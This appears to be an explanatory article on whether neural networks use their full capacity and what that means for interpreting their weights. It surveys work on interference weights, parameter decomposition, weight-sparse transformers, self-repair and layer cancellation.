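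Shi and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where each neuron had been representing many features. Image classifiers also improved. Those networks evidently had too few neurons, since they did better with more neurons and no additional nonzero weights.

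## What limited capacity implies for reading a network's weights

A network's weights are the same for every input, so someone who could read them would know what the network can do in general, not just what it did with one piece of text. How hard they are to read depends partly on how many are in use. If most are idle, a researcher could remove those and study the small mechanism that is left. If capacity is scarce, many mechanisms share the same weights, and a strong connection between two features may be a side effect of the sharing. A full explanation may then be longer than the network, because it has to describe each mechanism separately.

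The pentagon model, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows how sharing dimensions can mislead someone reading the weights. Its weight matrix has only 10 numbers, but they determine 25 connections, one from each input feature to each output. Five of these link a feature to itself, with a strength of 1, and perform the model's task. The other 20, with strengths of 0.31 or −0.81, are only interference. For example, feature 1 suppresses feature 3, which is useless. The ReLU discards the suppression when feature 1 occurs alone, and when both features occur, the suppression wipes out a correct reading of feature 3. Someone who didn't know the task might still conclude that feature 1 is supposed to suppress feature 3.

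### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer built at Anthropic and trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It converts each token it reads into 256 numbers and scores each possible next token using another 256. The two tables of these numbers hold about 2.1 million weights. Multiplying the tables gives a direct connection from every token to every possible next token, or 16.8 million in all.

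Researchers call these products virtual weights. The model has many more of them, which run through its attention heads and its 1,024 neurons. Because the neurons are polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They got these features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Altogether, the 2.9 million weights expand to about 331 million virtual weights.

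The training text includes capitalised titles of scientific papers, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight, meaning a connection between readable units that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. It does little damage because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions" so far that it gets almost no probability, so correcting the weight would barely reduce the training loss.

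Two measures were used to find interference weights without inspecting each one. A virtual weight's effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the strongest connections from "IN". The two most effective connections from "IN" are to "T" and "E", which both make sense as continuations.

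Some large virtual weights are informative. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. A feature that responds to line breaks in lists of code declarations is harder to read. Its connection from the line-break token is weak, and its strongest connections from tokens are negative and come from other kinds of blank space. Attention raises the feature's activation at both line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights cancel the increase at the other blank space. A reader who looked only for large positive weights would miss this mechanism.

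The next table shows what happened when Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective. A rise in loss of 0.01 nats means the model gives the right token about 1% less probability.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Compared with the original 2.9 million | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 times | 0.0001 nats |
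| 70% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.07 nats |
| 99% | 3.3 million | about the same | large |

Most virtual weights are nearly useless, as we would expect if many of the network's weights were idle, but the useful ones still outnumber its actual weights, as we would expect if capacity were scarce. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, which suggests that the model has well over 100 million helpful ones. Most of these help only a tiny amount. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of actual weights.

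The useless connections are not wasted capacity, because nobody can delete them individually from the real network. Changing any of the 256 numbers that represent "IN" changes all 4,096 of its direct connections, including the one to "E". Removing 70% of the virtual weights is therefore very different from pruning 70% of a network.

The size of the explanation also depends on the units, and Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would shorten it. For example, one connection from tokens that end words to tokens that begin them could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. The model was also trained on only about 34 tokens per weight, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections, but it might also have added more helpful ones.

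### Splitting the weights into parts

Instead of choosing readable units first and then working out how they connect, researchers can look for separate parts in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length:

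θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Gradient descent adjusts these components towards three goals. They should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions in few layers. Suppose one component stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the network's output when that fact is relevant and leave the output unchanged otherwise, even if the fact is spread over many neurons that also do other things.

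Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues first tried the method on the pentagon model. It found five components, one for each feature, and they pointed in almost exactly the right directions, though they were about 11% too short. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could find at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows. The method also found a component for each of 100 simple functions in a network with 50 neurons, although some components included part of a second function. So the method can separate mechanisms that share weights, at least when the experimenters know the right answer and can tune the settings until it works. The pentagon results were very sensitive to those settings.

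The second of these tests may be less relevant to scarcity than it looks. Shi and colleagues report that a later study examined what appears to be the same set-up and traced the network's good performance to an unintended mixing of features in the task. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* itself raised a similar doubt and avoided describing the network as computing in superposition.

The approach reached a language model in 2026. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights at the company Goodfire. They left out the vocabulary tables, which left 24 matrices with about 28 million weights. Each matrix W becomes a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

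W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures the activations' component along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u. A separate network predicts which subcomponents each token requires. Training then removes the others, wholly or partly, both in random combinations and in combinations that an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible. The prediction was right if the output hardly changes under these removals.

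The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and it did not use more when the experimenters raised the limit. The number used therefore probably reflects something about the network, unlike the number of units in a sparse autoencoder, which researchers choose. Each token required 205 subcomponents on average. Many subcomponents have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* takes this as evidence that language models' parameters are not impenetrably complex.

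The parts may be readable, but together they make a long description. Each subcomponent takes either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them take between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million for the matrices themselves. The description is also incomplete. When the model used only the subcomponents marked as necessary, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, the level it had reached after 12% of its original training.

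Some matrices did look underused. One matrix that controls attention in the second layer is 768 by 768, so it could have required up to 768 subcomponents, but the method found only 15 in use. Idle capacity may therefore be concentrated in a few places rather than spread evenly through the network.

In an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a small mechanism could easily be mistaken for the whole explanation. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Six subcomponents are enough to reproduce this prediction, and they form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other raises the probability of a pronoun after that verb. When every other subcomponent is switched off, the probability of "her" rises to 0.90.

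It matters a great deal whether the other subcomponents are on or off, so the rest of the network is not idle. When an optimiser chose which of them to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such choices kept 150 subcomponents instead of six, and even then the worst combination it found lowered the probability to 0.44. Many of the extra subcomponents presumably suppress other paths that would predict different words. So six subcomponents are sufficient for this prediction, but the model also uses others to make it.

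It is still uncertain how many subcomponents to count, because the test can also be too strict. An optimiser with enough steps can combine many small interference effects, none of which matters in normal use, into a large error. After 160 steps, it could make the decomposed language model's output almost unrelated to the original. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey argue that a useful explanation shouldn't have to survive every such attack, but they have no firm rule for where to stop.

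They also tested their understanding by editing the model. Several subcomponents respond to the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Changing what one of them writes made the model predict "o" next, which turns emoticons into surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed unusually self-contained, but the edit still showed that a single matrix held a part specific enough to change by hand.

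### Training networks with few connections

If sharing makes weights hard to read, a developer could try to prevent it during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept a smaller share as training went on, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

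Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could make the choice while every other unit stayed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in a circuit this small, they seem to have other uses.

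Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that studying readable models can show how ordinary ones work, though two models can fail in the same way for different reasons.

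For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, as we would expect if ordinary networks gain capacity by sharing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability. This estimate overstates the benefit of sharing, because present hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently and many neurons stopped working during training. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

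Making the networks wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their predictions and made them easier to read. This agrees with the experiment by Kong and colleagues, in which splitting neurons improved accuracy without adding nonzero weights. Part of the benefit may come from extra storage. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the choice of which weights to keep can store about 11 bits per nonzero weight, compared with the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in ordinary models. Counting nonzero weights therefore understates how much a sparse network can store.

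Follow-up work has given mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But Turner and colleagues describe a replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits can misrepresent what the sparse model does. The princess example suggests how that could happen, since a circuit can give the right answer without the parts the full model relies on.

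### Backup and cancellation in trained models

Some experiments seem to find spare parts in neural networks, though a network under pressure to use all its capacity shouldn't have any. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model of the same design as Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different prompt. When they disabled a layer that had been raising the score of the model's answer, a later attention layer often raised it more than before. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

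Nobody had disabled parts of this model during training, so there was no obvious reason for backups to develop. McGrath and colleagues wrote that the effect "appears to be a waste of parameters". They suggested that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network, which would make backups useful, but called this a conjecture.

Some of the 70% has a different cause. Late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the leading answer, perhaps to correct overconfidence. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the score and a later layer, in response, takes away 0.7. Disabling the attention layer removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. An experimenter would measure 0.7 of repair, although no other layer replaced the disabled layer's contribution.

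Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. In every family, the rest of the model compensated for the missing head, but usually only in part. The amount of compensation varied enormously from one token to the next, and on some tokens it exceeded the loss.

They also found a cause unrelated to spare weights. Before producing its output, a transformer divides its activations by their overall size. Disabling a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division enlarges what the other parts contribute. By a rough estimate, this step alone made up for 30% of a disabled head's effect.

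Even real backups may do other work. Researchers had previously found heads that copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and "backup" heads that did so only when the main ones were disabled. In more varied text, some of the backup heads copied names even with the main ones working. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer improves on a running guess, so a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. They call this speculative, and some common types of head don't seem to have backups. But if the suggestion is right, many backups do overlapping jobs in normal use rather than forming a reserve of idle weights.

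Layers also partly cancel one another's output in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the activations in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

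This cancellation probably helps the network, although it looks inefficient because only one layer can use the cancelled information. The pattern was absent before training and grew stronger as training continued. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The pattern was stronger for numbers and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. Someone reading the weights therefore has to consider that a feature written by one layer may be gone after the next.

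*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation, because the weights can move in certain directions without changing the output. For example, an attention head passes information through two matrices, and only their product matters, so doubling one and halving the other does not change the output. In the Goodfire model, these two matrices have 196,608 weights per head and 128 × 128, or 16,384, directions that leave the output unchanged, about 8% of the total.

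The design of the network guarantees that freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three other sources, which depend on what the network has learned:

- The activations entering a layer may always vary together. If one is always twice another, the weights that read them can change in ways that cancel out.
- Later layers may respond only to certain combinations of a layer's outputs, so changes that leave those combinations alone have no effect.
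- Several neurons may switch on for exactly the same inputs. They then act like a single linear step, and the weights can divide the work among them in many ways.

A network can have free directions even when it uses every weight, as the model y = (u + v)x showed. This kind of slack therefore doesn't mean that someone can delete some of the weights and be left with a small mechanism. It can even make a network harder to read, because many sets of weights do the same thing and training settles on one of them more or less arbitrarily.

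Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing networks in a form that doesn't depend on that choice. Such a description should take about as many numbers as the network's effective parameter count, which they define as twice a version of the learning coefficient. Their version measures how much the outputs differ from the original network's, rather than how much the loss rises, and ignores changes below a chosen tolerance. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, and the choice makes a large difference. In the one-layer transformer, raising the accepted increase in loss from 0.01 to 0.07 nats halves the number of virtual weights to explain.

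### Do larger models become easier to read?

Around 2017 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher now at Anthropic, drew a curve for a talk. It suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", and still stronger ones become clearer again. Olah later discussed the curve in a forum thread, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, and warned readers not to take it too seriously.

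The curve came from informal experience with image models. A network without hidden layers that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. AlexNet is noticeably easier, and a later network called InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah offered several possible reasons:

- Weak models may be unable to represent the right concepts, so they combine many bad rules of thumb that are more complicated than the truth.
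- Models trained on small or easy datasets may overfit, and features that fit a few particular examples are hard to interpret.
- The larger image models may happen to use less superposition, perhaps because they have more neurons.
- Overfitting may itself cause superposition, because a feature that detects one particular example is very rare, and rare features are the easiest to pack together.
- The pattern may be peculiar to image models, or to the few that Olah had studied.

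Olah suspected a mixture of these, and thought superposition was the main difficulty in language models. The toy models of Henighan and colleagues support the link with overfitting, because they stored individual examples in superposition when trained on little data. But if overfitting were the main problem, language models trained in a single pass over trillions of tokens should be among the easiest to read.

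Neel Nanda objected that the curve doesn't fit language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. He had also found a very clean mechanism in a tiny network for modular addition, and suggested that inputs made of separate symbols lead to tidier mechanisms than images do. The study by Turner and colleagues qualifies his point, because a one-layer transformer may be easier to interpret than a large one but still has millions of useful connections to explain.

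The two sides may also have had different quantities in mind. Someone in the thread pointed out that researchers might be able to explain more of a larger model's abilities in total, but a smaller share of them. Existing measurements can't settle the question either. Common scores for how interpretable a model's features are can be as high for a large transformer with random weights as for a trained one, so we learn little about what training does by comparing these scores across sizes. Gao and colleagues found that width helps when the number of nonzero weights is fixed, but developers normally increase that number when they build larger models, and the larger models learn more.

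A related dispute is whether a trained network's behaviour can be described compactly. In an online exchange, one participant argued that ordinary training puts few constraints on a network's complexity, so there is no reason to expect a language model's behaviour to compress very much. Lucius Bushnaq replied that training strongly favours simple solutions even without weight decay or any other explicit pressure. Simple solutions have a lower learning coefficient, so they take up more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find one. Bushnaq thought this explains why networks generalise at all, and why a transformer trained to predict internet text learns to write while a giant polynomial would not.

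The other participant accepted this but doubted that it would be enough. Training might reduce a trillion weights to the equivalent of 100 million, which is still far too many for a person to understand. Evidence from small models supports this doubt. The Goodfire model has only 67 million weights, and its researchers did not attempt a full account of the 150 subcomponents involved in producing a single pronoun.
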